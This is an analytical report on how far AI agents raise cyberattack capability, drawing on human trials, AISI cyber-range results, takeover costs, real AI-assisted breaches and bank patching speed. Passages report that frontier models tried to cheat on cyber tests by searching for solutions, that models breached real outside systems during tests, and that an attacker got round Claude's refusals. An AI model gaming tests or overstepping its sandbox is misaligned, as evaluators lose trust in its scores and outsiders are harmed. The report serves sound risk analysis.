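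The models were newer than those in the trial, and they now carried out the attack themselves instead of advising a person. A study of a university hacking contest helps to separate the effects of these two changes. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, gave 41 contestants an AI assistant for a 24-hour event with 17 new challenges and recorded what they asked it. Most contestants were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest.

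The contestants often limited what the AI could do by writing vague requests, leaving out details the model needed, or repeating the same question in the hope of a better answer. More expert contestants gave it fuller technical information and got better results. People who knew little about security but a lot about AI reached competitive scores, so experience with AI made up for some lack of security knowledge. By the end, the contestants as a group trusted AI less than at the start, mostly because of its faulty reasoning and made-up details.

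The researchers also ran agents on the same challenges without a person directing each step. They tried 12 combinations of four agent programs and three Claude models. The best combination scored 4,900 of a possible 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32. It took about a fifth of the human teams' total time. All four agent programs did badly with weaker models, so taking people out of the process helped only when the model was good enough. The best of the 12 results also overstates what a real attacker could expect, since an attacker wouldn't know in advance which combination to choose.

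Trials with human volunteers take so long that this will probably keep happening. AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 80% of the time at security tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Its previous estimate was a doubling every eight months. At the newer rate, the horizon would have more than tripled between the start of RAND's trial and its publication.

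RAND's first report was therefore sound evidence about chatbots in 2025, but a poor guide to what a novice could do when it was published. A bank that read it in May and concluded that unskilled attackers were still a minor worry would have been relying on a limit that agents had removed in April.

A low-skilled attacker used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to break into 14 companies, often giving the agents only vague instructions, according to researchers at the security company OALABS (Help Net Security, *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*, 2026). Nobody knows how many of the 14 he could have breached without the agents, but the case is some evidence that the result of RAND's retest can hold outside a laboratory.

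### Novices and experts

Other studies from the chatbot period also found that novices gained more than experts, but they measured different things, so their figures can't simply be averaged.

*Script Kiddie Uplift* (Che, Poveda and colleagues, ICLR 2026) studies "script kiddies", or opportunistic attackers with little skill. In its human experiment, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight tasks, some with code written by mid-2025 models and some with only the internet. Attempts with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

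That result is statistically significant, but the result of a second analysis in the same study is not. The second analysis compared the groups task by task and estimated a 59% chance (interval 46% to 72%) that a random person with AI would do better than a random person without it, where 50% would mean no difference. It used only eight tasks, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Together, the two results suggest that AI helped on these tasks, but it is less certain whether it would help on others.

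Che and colleagues also found that weaker performers gained most. Among novices who did tasks both with and without AI, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Some of that gain may not come from AI, because people who score badly partly through bad luck will usually do better next time even without it. Unlike RAND's participants, the researchers rarely saw the models refuse.

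The best evidence on both novices and experts comes from *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its original code. Basque, Doria and colleagues recruited 24 novices and 24 experts. Each person examined two programs of similar difficulty, with AI available for one chosen at random, and then explained in writing how each program worked. Two graders marked each explanation out of 8, and the researchers calculated a rate of understanding by dividing the mark by the time taken.

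With AI, the novices' average rate rose by about 98%, and the researchers no longer found a statistically significant difference between them and the experts. The study had so few participants that it could have detected only a large difference, so the two groups may still have differed. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the paper gives the novices' rate without AI as 0.04 points a minute in one place and 0.06 in another. Their rate with AI was 0.07, so the gain would be much smaller if the higher figure is correct.

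The experts' slight improvement with AI was not statistically significant. AI saved them time by quickly recognising standard code, but they spent more than three times as long on two custom-written pieces when they had AI. The models also did worse on longer sections of code. These weaknesses could matter for old banking systems, where much of the code is a bank's own and few people have seen it. However, the participants used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were much less capable than those of late 2026.

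False leads from AI were rare but time-consuming. The model led three people to report a serious flaw that did not exist, and each spent more than three times the average time on that code. According to a summary from EURECOM, a French engineering school whose researchers took part in the study, AI produced false leads in about 20% of sessions. The paper supports a narrower claim, because it found misunderstandings in 20 of 96 written explanations and half of those came from people working without AI.

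EURECOM compares the experts' result with a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which experienced software developers were 19% slower when they could use AI tools. They lost time checking and correcting what the AI had written. Skilled attackers may have faced the same problem with models of that period, since a suggestion only helps experts if they can check it faster than they could do the work alone.

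By November 2025, teams of experts were getting more out of AI. Hack The Box, a company that sells security training, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a three-day contest with 36 challenges. In Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5%. The AI teams were about 1.4 times as fast overall, but 4.1 times as fast among the top 5%. Lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because their agents got stuck in loops, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026).

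Experts seem to have used AI mainly to speed up work they could already do. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved 32. Because faster experts can attack more targets, they could be at least as serious a problem for a bank as more capable novices.

However, these teams chose whether to use AI, so the contest was not a randomized trial. Teams that set up AI agents were probably more committed than the average entrant. More than half of the human-only teams that attempted a challenge solved nothing, compared with just over a quarter of the AI teams. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7 rather than 3.2. Casual entrants may therefore account for much of the headline figure. Hack The Box also has an interest in persuading companies that their staff need training in AI.

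AI agents can therefore help both novices and experts. A novice can hand over most of the work, and an expert can supervise more of it at once. Chatbots in 2024 and 2025 mainly helped novices, and a person still had to carry out the model's advice and notice its mistakes. There is no reliable estimate of either gain from agents, because the evidence for novices now comes mainly from RAND's retest and the evidence for experts from a contest without random assignment.

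### What a trial can still measure

Agents are much easier to test than people. Researchers can run the same challenge dozens of times in a day and repeat it whenever a company releases a new model. A trial with people needs new volunteers each time, because earlier volunteers have already seen the tasks. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that reviewers ask for results on another model as if a trial were "a static benchmark that you can just re-run".

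An attack still depends on people for tasks that agents' scores don't measure, such as choosing a target, recognising a false result and deciding when to give up. A useful trial in 2027 would give agents to actual novices and see how often they achieve what RAND's researchers did. Any large shortfall would show how much skill an attacker still needs, but if novices came close, there would be little reason to keep measuring human skill on such tasks.

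The volunteers would still be stand-ins for real criminals, who can't sign up for a trial. Students and security professionals have different motives and don't risk arrest. Organisers also have to restrict the task to make it manageable. Another interviewee warned that finding no uplift on one route to an attack doesn't rule out uplift on others.

RAND compared AI with no AI, but attackers already have older models, so organisers should also compare a new model with those. Comparing each model only with the previous one, however, could hide the total increase. Suppose a novice succeeds 5% of the time without AI, and three successive models raise this to 20%, 35% and 50%. Each release adds 15 points and might look acceptable, but together they make the novice ten times as likely to succeed. A trial with three groups, one without AI, one with an older public model and one with the new model,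 would measure both the latest increase and the total. It would need 50% more volunteers than an equally precise two-group trial.

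## Do test results hold for real, defended systems?

AI agents solved the challenges in RAND's retest while nobody was trying to stop them. AISI has also mostly tested models on networks that no one was defending. In November 2026, OpenAI's newest model took over the hardest of these networks in all 12 attempts. Attackers are also using AI in more real attacks, though ordinary precautions would have removed most of the weaknesses they exploited. No public test has yet shown how the best models would do against a bank whose staff are watching for intruders.

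### AISI's two kinds of test

AISI's narrow tests are 95 capture-the-flag tasks that each test one skill, such as reverse engineering or finding a weakness in a website. The tasks have four levels of difficulty. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest tasks suit someone with a technical job who knows little about security, and the hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

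In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 passed about half. The order of the top two means little, because AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported 73% for Mythos Preview a few weeks earlier. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than its later score differs from GPT-5.5's. The rise over time is much clearer, since no model could complete an expert task before April 2025.

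By May, the narrow tasks were becoming too easy to show differences between the best models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Without the limit, success rates were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon.

The other kind of test uses a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can safely try a multi-step attack. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers in four parts of a company network. The attacker starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

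In May, AISI reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished the first range in six of ten attempts, up from three. Chance could explain that increase, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (the 95% confidence interval). But the later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never completed it, so the improvement was probably real.

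AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates a company that produces sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

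GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of 12 successes in a row. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The UK's AI minister said the government had not expected a model to solve Zero Energy until 2027, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

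AISI calls these results "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error gave the model a head start, so the result may overstate how well it would do on the network as designed. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work.

Cheating can raise scores too. Every frontier model AISI examined tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the most likely to search the internet for solutions. Such searches are less of a worry with Zero Energy, because the models solved it the first time AISI used it, when few, if any, solutions could have been online.

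### What a takeover costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated that each attempt by Mythos Preview costs $5,000–$10,000. With three successes in ten attempts, a complete takeover of The Last Ones costs about $17,000–$33,000. If the true success rate could be anywhere from 7% to 65%, that range widens to about $8,000–$150,000.

The price per attempt also looks too high. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 at about $85. Aldasoro and colleagues' estimate for the similar Opus 4.8 works out at $1,000–$2,000 for the same number of tokens. The estimates probably differ because an agent resends much of the same text to the model at every step, and AI companies charge far less for text the model has just processed. The figures from Aldasoro and colleagues imply that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much as an Opus model, so a Mythos run would cost about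 $425 by AISI's way of counting.

| Model and range | Cost per attempt | Successes | Cost per takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version, The Last Ones | $5,000–$10,000 | 3 of 10 | $17,000–$33,000 |
| Mythos Preview, later version, The Last Ones | $5,000–$10,000 | 6 of 10 | $8,300–$17,000 |
| The same, with the price recalculated | about $425 | 6 of 10 | about $710 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | $429 (median) | 11 of 11 | about $430 |
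| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 | about $170 |

The figures for the Astra models are approximate, because a few expensive runs could raise the average above the median, and the count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish. But Zero Energy is the harder range, so costs have probably fallen more since April than the table shows. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

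DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost AISI an estimated $1.19 per run on The Last Ones. It did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, and neither model ever finished.

These figures cover only the model's work inside the network. A real attacker also has to choose a target, get in, and profit from the access. Even so, at a few hundred dollars per takeover, the price of AI would deter hardly any attackers. Getting a capable model without safeguards may be harder than paying for it. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get around the cybersecurity safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request and try again, but an attack needs many answers, and repeated attempts give OpenAI more chances to notice the account.

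Those protections don't apply to open-weight models, which users can download, modify and run on their own computers. In July, AISI estimated that the best of these were four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, was still well behind the frontier on The Last Ones in July. If the four-to-seven-month gap holds, an open-weight model could match GPT-6.2 Astra between about March and June 2027. But AISI warns that the gap may change and that its July estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

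### What changes when someone defends the network

AISI's early ranges had no security staff, no software for detecting intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy was better protected but also had no human defence team. A model could therefore try actions that would have exposed it in a real company.

Even a small chance of being noticed can matter a great deal in a long attack. Suppose an attacker has to complete 32 steps, as in The Last Ones, and defenders have the same independent chance of noticing and stopping the attack at each one:

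chance of finishing unnoticed = (1 − chance of being stopped at each step)³²

| Chance of being stopped at each step | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 2% | 52% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 10% | 3% |

These percentages are invented, and real defenders notice some steps much more easily than others. But they show how a model that always succeeds on an undefended range could fail four times out of five against defenders who miss 95% of its steps. The extra attempts would cost the attacker little money, but each failure would warn the bank.

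Defenders would also have time to notice an attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours. An alert team might need much less time than that, but Equifax took 76 days to notice that attackers were stealing its data. The model might take longer if it had to avoid detection.

A few researchers have added defenders to their tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker on several networks, first alone and then against AI agents that strengthened the network's settings, looked for intruders and responded to them. The attacker achieved between 41% and 100% of its goals without defenders, depending on the network, and between 0% and 55% with them.

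How much defence helped depended heavily on the network. On a military-style range, the attacker took over all 16 computers when there was no defender and none when an AI agent defended them. On a range modelled on a business, defence slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier speed and cut the number of computers it took over by 45%, but did not keep it out. The second result is probably the better guide for banks, because their networks are more like a business's.

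The defending agents had advantages that a bank might not give them. In one arrangement, a single agent had full control of every machine and could change security settings across the network within minutes. A bank would be reluctant to allow that on systems that process payments. On the business range, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast as the larger model. But it locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defender. Some of the tests lasted only an hour. Some of the researchers work for companies that sell security agents or cyber ranges.

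Commercial security products are harder to simulate. Many companies install endpoint detection and response, software that watches each computer for suspicious activity and can block it. According to *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026), leading products now contain AI that makes its own decisions, which outsiders can't inspect. Prinos and Brush built a test in which an automated attacker faces Microsoft's product while AI agents try to improve the product's settings. The test is mainly about the defending agents, but AISI could put the same kind of security product into its ranges.

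Models also do worse on real or recent software than their best scores suggest. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI testing company Irregular, reports that on challenges using real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the top level. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved 14–17% at each of the first three levels. GPT-6 Astra also solved 20 of 22 shorter challenges at least once, including some on avoiding detection. Counting a challenge as solved after one success in several tries may overstate how well an attacker would do, because an intruder whom a bank notices on the first try may not get another.

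noze's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a similar gap. The model scored 100% on a standard test of writing exploits but 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. It may have learned about some of the older flaws during training, or the newer ones may simply be harder. In either case, the lower score is the better guide to how the model would do with a flaw that someone has only just found.

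Some evidence suggests that AI's skills carry over to defended systems. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for mistakes in a copy of its own cloud platform, which it describes as a defended environment. AISI reports that the models helped its staff find several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff knew the system and wanted the models to succeed, so this was easier than breaking in from outside. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test on a university network of about 8,000 computers, in which a team of AI agents did better than nine of the ten human testers. That test shows that agents can find weaknesses on a large, live network, but not whether they could evade people trying to remove them.

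### How a bank differs from the simulated company

Besides an ordinary office network, a bank has a core banking system, cloud services and connections to payment networks. PYMNTS's *Banking’s Next AI Risk Is Cyber Autonomy* notes that these technologies depend on each other. The Last Ones has about 20 computers, while a large bank has many thousands. A larger network can give an attacker more places to look for a mistake, but it also makes it harder to work out which system does what.

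The test also stops too early to represent a theft. In The Last Ones, the model succeeds once it controls the network, but the thieves in the Bangladesh Bank case had that much control and still failed to get most of the money they tried to steal. The test result is more relevant to ransomware, which doesn't require a fraudulent payment.

Small banks may look more like the simulated company. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company networks once it had access to them. This description could fit some small banks' office networks, but not necessarily their core systems, which many small banks rent from a provider with its own defences.

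Old technology could make a bank easier or harder to attack than Zero Energy, depending on how well the bank isolates it. The experiments the Astra models ran suggest that an unfamiliar system may not hold them back for long.

No public evaluation of AI attackers appears to have modelled a bank's network. Researchers could simulate one, since companies already sell network simulations for training. SimSpace, for instance, offers financial firms simulations of their own networks, where they can rehearse ransomware attacks and try out AI agents. Banks may have privately run frontier models on such simulations. They have good reason not to publish anything the models found, but they could publish how often attacks succeeded and how quickly their staff noticed them.

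### AI in real attacks

The largest public record of how attackers use AI comes from Anthropic. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper for financial supervisors, reports that the company studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found that people had used Claude at every stage of an attack. They most often asked for help disabling or avoiding security controls, then for help with preparations such as setting up fake emails and websites. They asked for help with the later stages less often, though these requests became more common over the year.

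Anthropic rated 33% of the users as medium or high risk in the first half of the period and 56% in the second. Crisanto and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has made serious attacks easier. That is plausible, but Anthropic may also have become better at catching the more serious attackers. The study counts what people did with Claude, so it can't show how many attacks succeeded or how many would have succeeded without Claude.

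One of the best-documented cases is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies between December 2025 and February 2026. A single attacker used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data on up to 195 million people. The tools searched for weaknesses, helped exploit them and turned information from hundreds of servers into a form the attacker could use. Crisanto and colleagues say this work would normally take a team of analysts.

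A person still directed the campaign and got into several of the agencies without AI. Claude repeatedly refused requests or asked for proof that the work was authorised, but the attacker found ways round this. Gambit Security, which published the original account, estimates that Claude Code carried out 75% of the remote hacking activity. That figure is AI's share of the work, which is not the same as uplift. A skilled attacker working by hand might still have broken into these agencies, but probably fewer of them in the same two months. Patches, new passwords or better separation between systems could have removed many of the weaknesses.

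Crisanto and colleagues describe another case in which Claude Code ran commands, exploited flaws, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, with a person stepping in only at a few key moments. A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fits this description. Anthropic said a group backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including financial institutions, and had got into a small number of them. It did not name any bank that had lost data or money.

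Officials' reports changed during autumn 2026. In late September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that nobody had yet seen attacks rise to match the summer's extra patches. On 3 November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) still reported that exploitation had not risen to match the number of flaws being found. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

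These statements can all be true. The NCSC may have needed until late November to recognise a rise that began in September. Attackers may also have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway, in which case AI-assisted attacks would grow faster than the total. The NCSC has not published figures that would distinguish between these explanations.

Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers are using software designed for authorised security testing, often with cheap open models. These AI agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit no new weaknesses, and their tools were already available to attackers. They are also "noisy", or easy to detect, though the NCSC warns that later versions may not be. It believes that good basic security would prevent nearly all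 the attacks it has seen.

Real attackers therefore seem to be well behind the models in AISI's tests. The Astra models did original research on a well-protected network, while the attackers the NCSC describes are finding old mistakes more quickly. These attackers may not have access to better models yet, or they may not need them while so many organisations leave known weaknesses open. If they switch to better models once these become available, the NCSC's reassurance about basic security could soon be out of date.

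There is especially little evidence about banks. Crisanto and colleagues were writing for financial supervisors, but the case they chose to study in detail was the attack on the Mexican government. The other recent targets that Geo News lists are the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Ghana's central bank has not confirmed that AI played a part in November's attacks on the country's banks. Banks may have stronger defences than government agencies, or they may be better at keeping incidents quiet, but outsiders can't tell which without counts of failed attacks.

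During security tests in summer 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also got into real outside systems by accident, mostly using basic methods such as reusing exposed passwords. AISI paused its riskiest tests after an incident of its own, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

### What would show that test scores predict success

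The most direct check would be to run several models, both weak and strong, on a range and then on a defended copy of a real bank's network. The results would give a rate for how well success carries over:

transfer rate = success rate on the defended network ÷ success rate on the range

Suppose three models take over the range in 30%, 60% and 90% of attempts, and the defended network in 3%, 6% and 9%. The transfer rate is 10% for all three, so a bank could use a fourth model's range score to forecast its success rate against real defences. But if all three took over the defended network in 3% of attempts, a higher range score would not predict more success there. Something the range doesn't test, such as avoiding detection, would be limiting all three equally.

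Because successes would be rare, such a study would need about 240 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% success rate from a 9% one. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, model usage would cost about $40,000. The defenders' time would cost far more. Defenders would also get better with practice, so the organisers would need to rotate teams and vary the order of the models. Recording how far each attack got before someone noticed would give useful results from fewer attempts.

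The organisers should also publish their forecasts before the test. Otherwise any result would be too easy to explain afterwards, by pointing to the missing defenders if the models fail or to the bank's old systems if they succeed. Authorised attacks on banks' live systems could also help check whether the copy was realistic.

Real incidents can also provide evidence if agencies record how well defended the victims were. The NCSC says that nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it sees were preventable. If range scores predict success against well-defended organisations, then as attackers get models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, a larger share of victims should be organisations that had installed their patches, separated their systems and had staff watching the network. Agencies could publish that share every few months without naming any victim.

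## Can banks fix flaws faster than attackers use them?

The NCSC thinks basic security would stop most current AI-assisted attacks. A large part of that security is installing patches, which often takes banks weeks. In tests that Anthropic published in June, Mythos Preview turned some new patches into working exploits within hours. Banks can't patch every system that quickly, and for some old systems no patch exists. But when two serious flaws exposed much of the web in October, attackers seem to have achieved very little in the first few days.

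### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

By custom, researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. If a patch comes out sooner, they publish about 45 days after the patch so that users have time to install it, according to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing. A maker with no deadline could leave the flaw open indefinitely, but if the deadline were very short, attackers could read the details before a patch existed.

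The custom works best if nobody else finds the flaw during the wait. That is less likely when many people can run similar AI models over the same code. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found 18 flaws in Anthropic's public record that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

Most of the bank's work begins when the patch comes out. Its staff first have to find out whether and where the bank uses the affected software. Equifax failed to do this in 2017. Then they rank the flaw against all the others. Public databases score severity up to 10, and 9 or more counts as critical. The score describes the flaw in general, so the bank also has to consider whether outsiders can reach the system, what the system does and what else protects it.

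Next, staff install the patch on a copy of the system. They check that payments, interest calculations and overnight batch runs still give the right results, and that connected systems still work. This testing is especially slow for an old core banking system, because few people know what all the results should be and other programs may depend on its bugs.

The tested patch then waits for a change window, a period when the bank allows changes to live systems. Change windows are often at night or on a weekend, and rarely at the end of a month, when many salaries go out. Staff install the patch on a few machines, watch for problems, and then patch the rest. They also have to patch the backup systems, or the flaw will return when the bank next switches to them.

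A hypothetical bank might take two days to rank a flaw, ten to test the patch, seven to wait for a change window and four to install it, for a total of 23 days. If AI halved the testing time, the total would still be 18 days. To finish within a day, the bank would have to change every step.

Skipping tests to fix flaws faster can cause the kind of outage that an attacker might. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security company, crashed Windows computers around the world. The ESRB cites an estimate that this cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion.

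A bank can compare the two risks roughly:

expected loss from testing first = days of tests × daily chance of an attack × loss from an attack

expected loss from skipping tests = chance that the patch fails × loss from an outage

Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $10 million outage, so skipping the tests costs $200,000 on average. The tests take ten days, and an attack in that time would cost $100 million. If the chance of an attack is 0.01% a day, waiting for the tests costs about $100,000 on average, so the bank should test first. If AI raises that chance to 0.1% a day, waiting costs about $1 million, so the bank should install the patch at once. But if isolating the system keeps the chance down to 0.005% a day, waiting costs about $50,000, and the bank should test first.

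These figures are invented, and the example assumes that tests catch every bad patch, but it shows why one patching speed won't suit a whole bank. The ESAs' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), a statement from the EU's three financial authorities, suggests automated patching for high-risk systems. It also recommends clear criteria for which patches to automate, enough automated tests, and a way to reverse bad patches. Many old systems lack such tests, so a bank may have to write them before it can patch faster.

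### Why a patch can reveal the flaw

A patch changes the part of the program that contains the flaw, so anyone with both the old and new versions can compare them to greatly narrow down where the flaw is. Until recently, writing an exploit still took long enough to give banks time to patch.

Banks have never had guaranteed time to fix a flaw before attackers use it. People were looking for the flaw behind the Equifax breach within two days of a public warning. But *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 analysis in which attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws. The 2017 WannaCry attack spread around the world 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it.

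Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic gave several of the company's models recent patches for 18 flaws in Firefox and 21 in Windows. Mythos Preview produced eight working exploits for each product. It finished the first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, the slowest Windows exploit took about 5.7 hours. The Windows exploits cost roughly $2,000 each.

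The researchers compared this with a Microsoft service that installs Windows patches automatically. It typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's computers, and it forces them to restart only on day 11. Firefox's code is public, so a fix can appear in the code before users receive it. For the patches in the study, the median gap was 19 days. Mozilla has since moved its smaller Firefox releases from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

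The results also cast doubt on how banks rank flaws. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14 and built a complete exploit for one rated "unlikely". Triggering a flaw is only a step towards exploiting it, but a rating based on how hard people find the work may be a poor guide to what a model can do. A bank that fixes low-rated flaws last could be delaying fixes for some that a model can exploit.

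These conditions favoured the model. Anthropic had switched off the model's safeguards, but Mythos Preview still failed to exploit more than half of the flaws. The Firefox tests used one component rather than the whole browser, and the Windows flaws were useful only to someone who could already run programs on the computer. An attacker would also have to find victims and avoid detection. But Mythos Preview dates from April, and later models may do better.

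No one has published a similar test on core banking software. An attacker would need both the unpatched and patched versions to compare them, and core providers give their patches only to customers. That probably gives banks more time than Firefox users have, although a patch sent to hundreds of small banks is hard to keep secret.

### More flaws to fix

Banks have more flaws to patch and less time to patch them. The BIS count of new critical flaws roughly doubled in spring 2026, from about 10 to almost 20 a day, though the latest average covers only seven weeks. Aldasoro and colleagues think AI coding tools may also have contributed to an earlier rise, around 2022. Firefox's monthly security fixes increased more sharply, to six times their previous number after the Mythos announcement.

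People usually report software flaws so that the maker can fix them, so a higher count of published flaws can mean that software is becoming safer. But each fix also gives banks more work, which can pile up quickly.

Suppose 2% of critical flaws affect software that a bank uses, and the bank can test and install patches for ten a month. If ten new critical flaws appear worldwide each day, about six a month affect the bank, and it keeps up. If 20 appear each day, about 12 a month affect it, so it falls behind by about two a month and has about 24 unpatched critical flaws after a year. Spending more on patching would help only if the money went to the step that was slowing the process, such as testing or the number of change windows.

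Large American banks came under pressure to fix flaws faster within weeks of getting Mythos Preview. Unnamed sources in Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) said the model found hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity and was good at combining minor flaws into a serious one. Banks were patching in days some flaws that they might earlier have left for weeks, and the sources expected them to take systems offline more often as a result. The sources also described pressure to upgrade old technology that was reaching the end of its support.

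### What defenders achieved with the same models

Project Glasswing gave defenders a lead of several months by letting them use a model that the public could not. Most of the roughly 50 early partners each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software within a month. Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model.

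Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and serious. Mythos Preview had a much lower rate of false alarms than the small models in AISLE's tests, partly because it could run the software to test whether suspected flaws were real.

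Fixing the flaws was far slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers by that date, and they had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Some reports were only weeks old, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches. But several maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, said they had too much to do, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

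Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's public record again nearly five months into the project. Anthropic had reported about a tenth of its 26,153 suspected flaws to maintainers. The record listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, although Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 as patched. Even by the dashboard's count, more than four-fifths of the reported flaws that Anthropic had not withdrawn were still unfixed.

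Garrity doubts Anthropic's figure for the share of flaws that are real, which was 91.4% by then, because the record contains more withdrawn reports than fixed ones. The record may still be consistent with that figure. Withdrawn reports make up 9% of it, about what you would expect from Anthropic's figure if the rest turn out to be real. Some may not, since maintainers had yet to settle most of them. Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. A bank that relied on Claude's ratings would treat too many flaws as urgent, which would slow its response to the ones that are.

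The security specialist Bruce Schneier was also suspicious of how few flaws had patches, and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details (Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic says that publishing the details early would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but it doesn't explain why the totals in Anthropic's records disagree.

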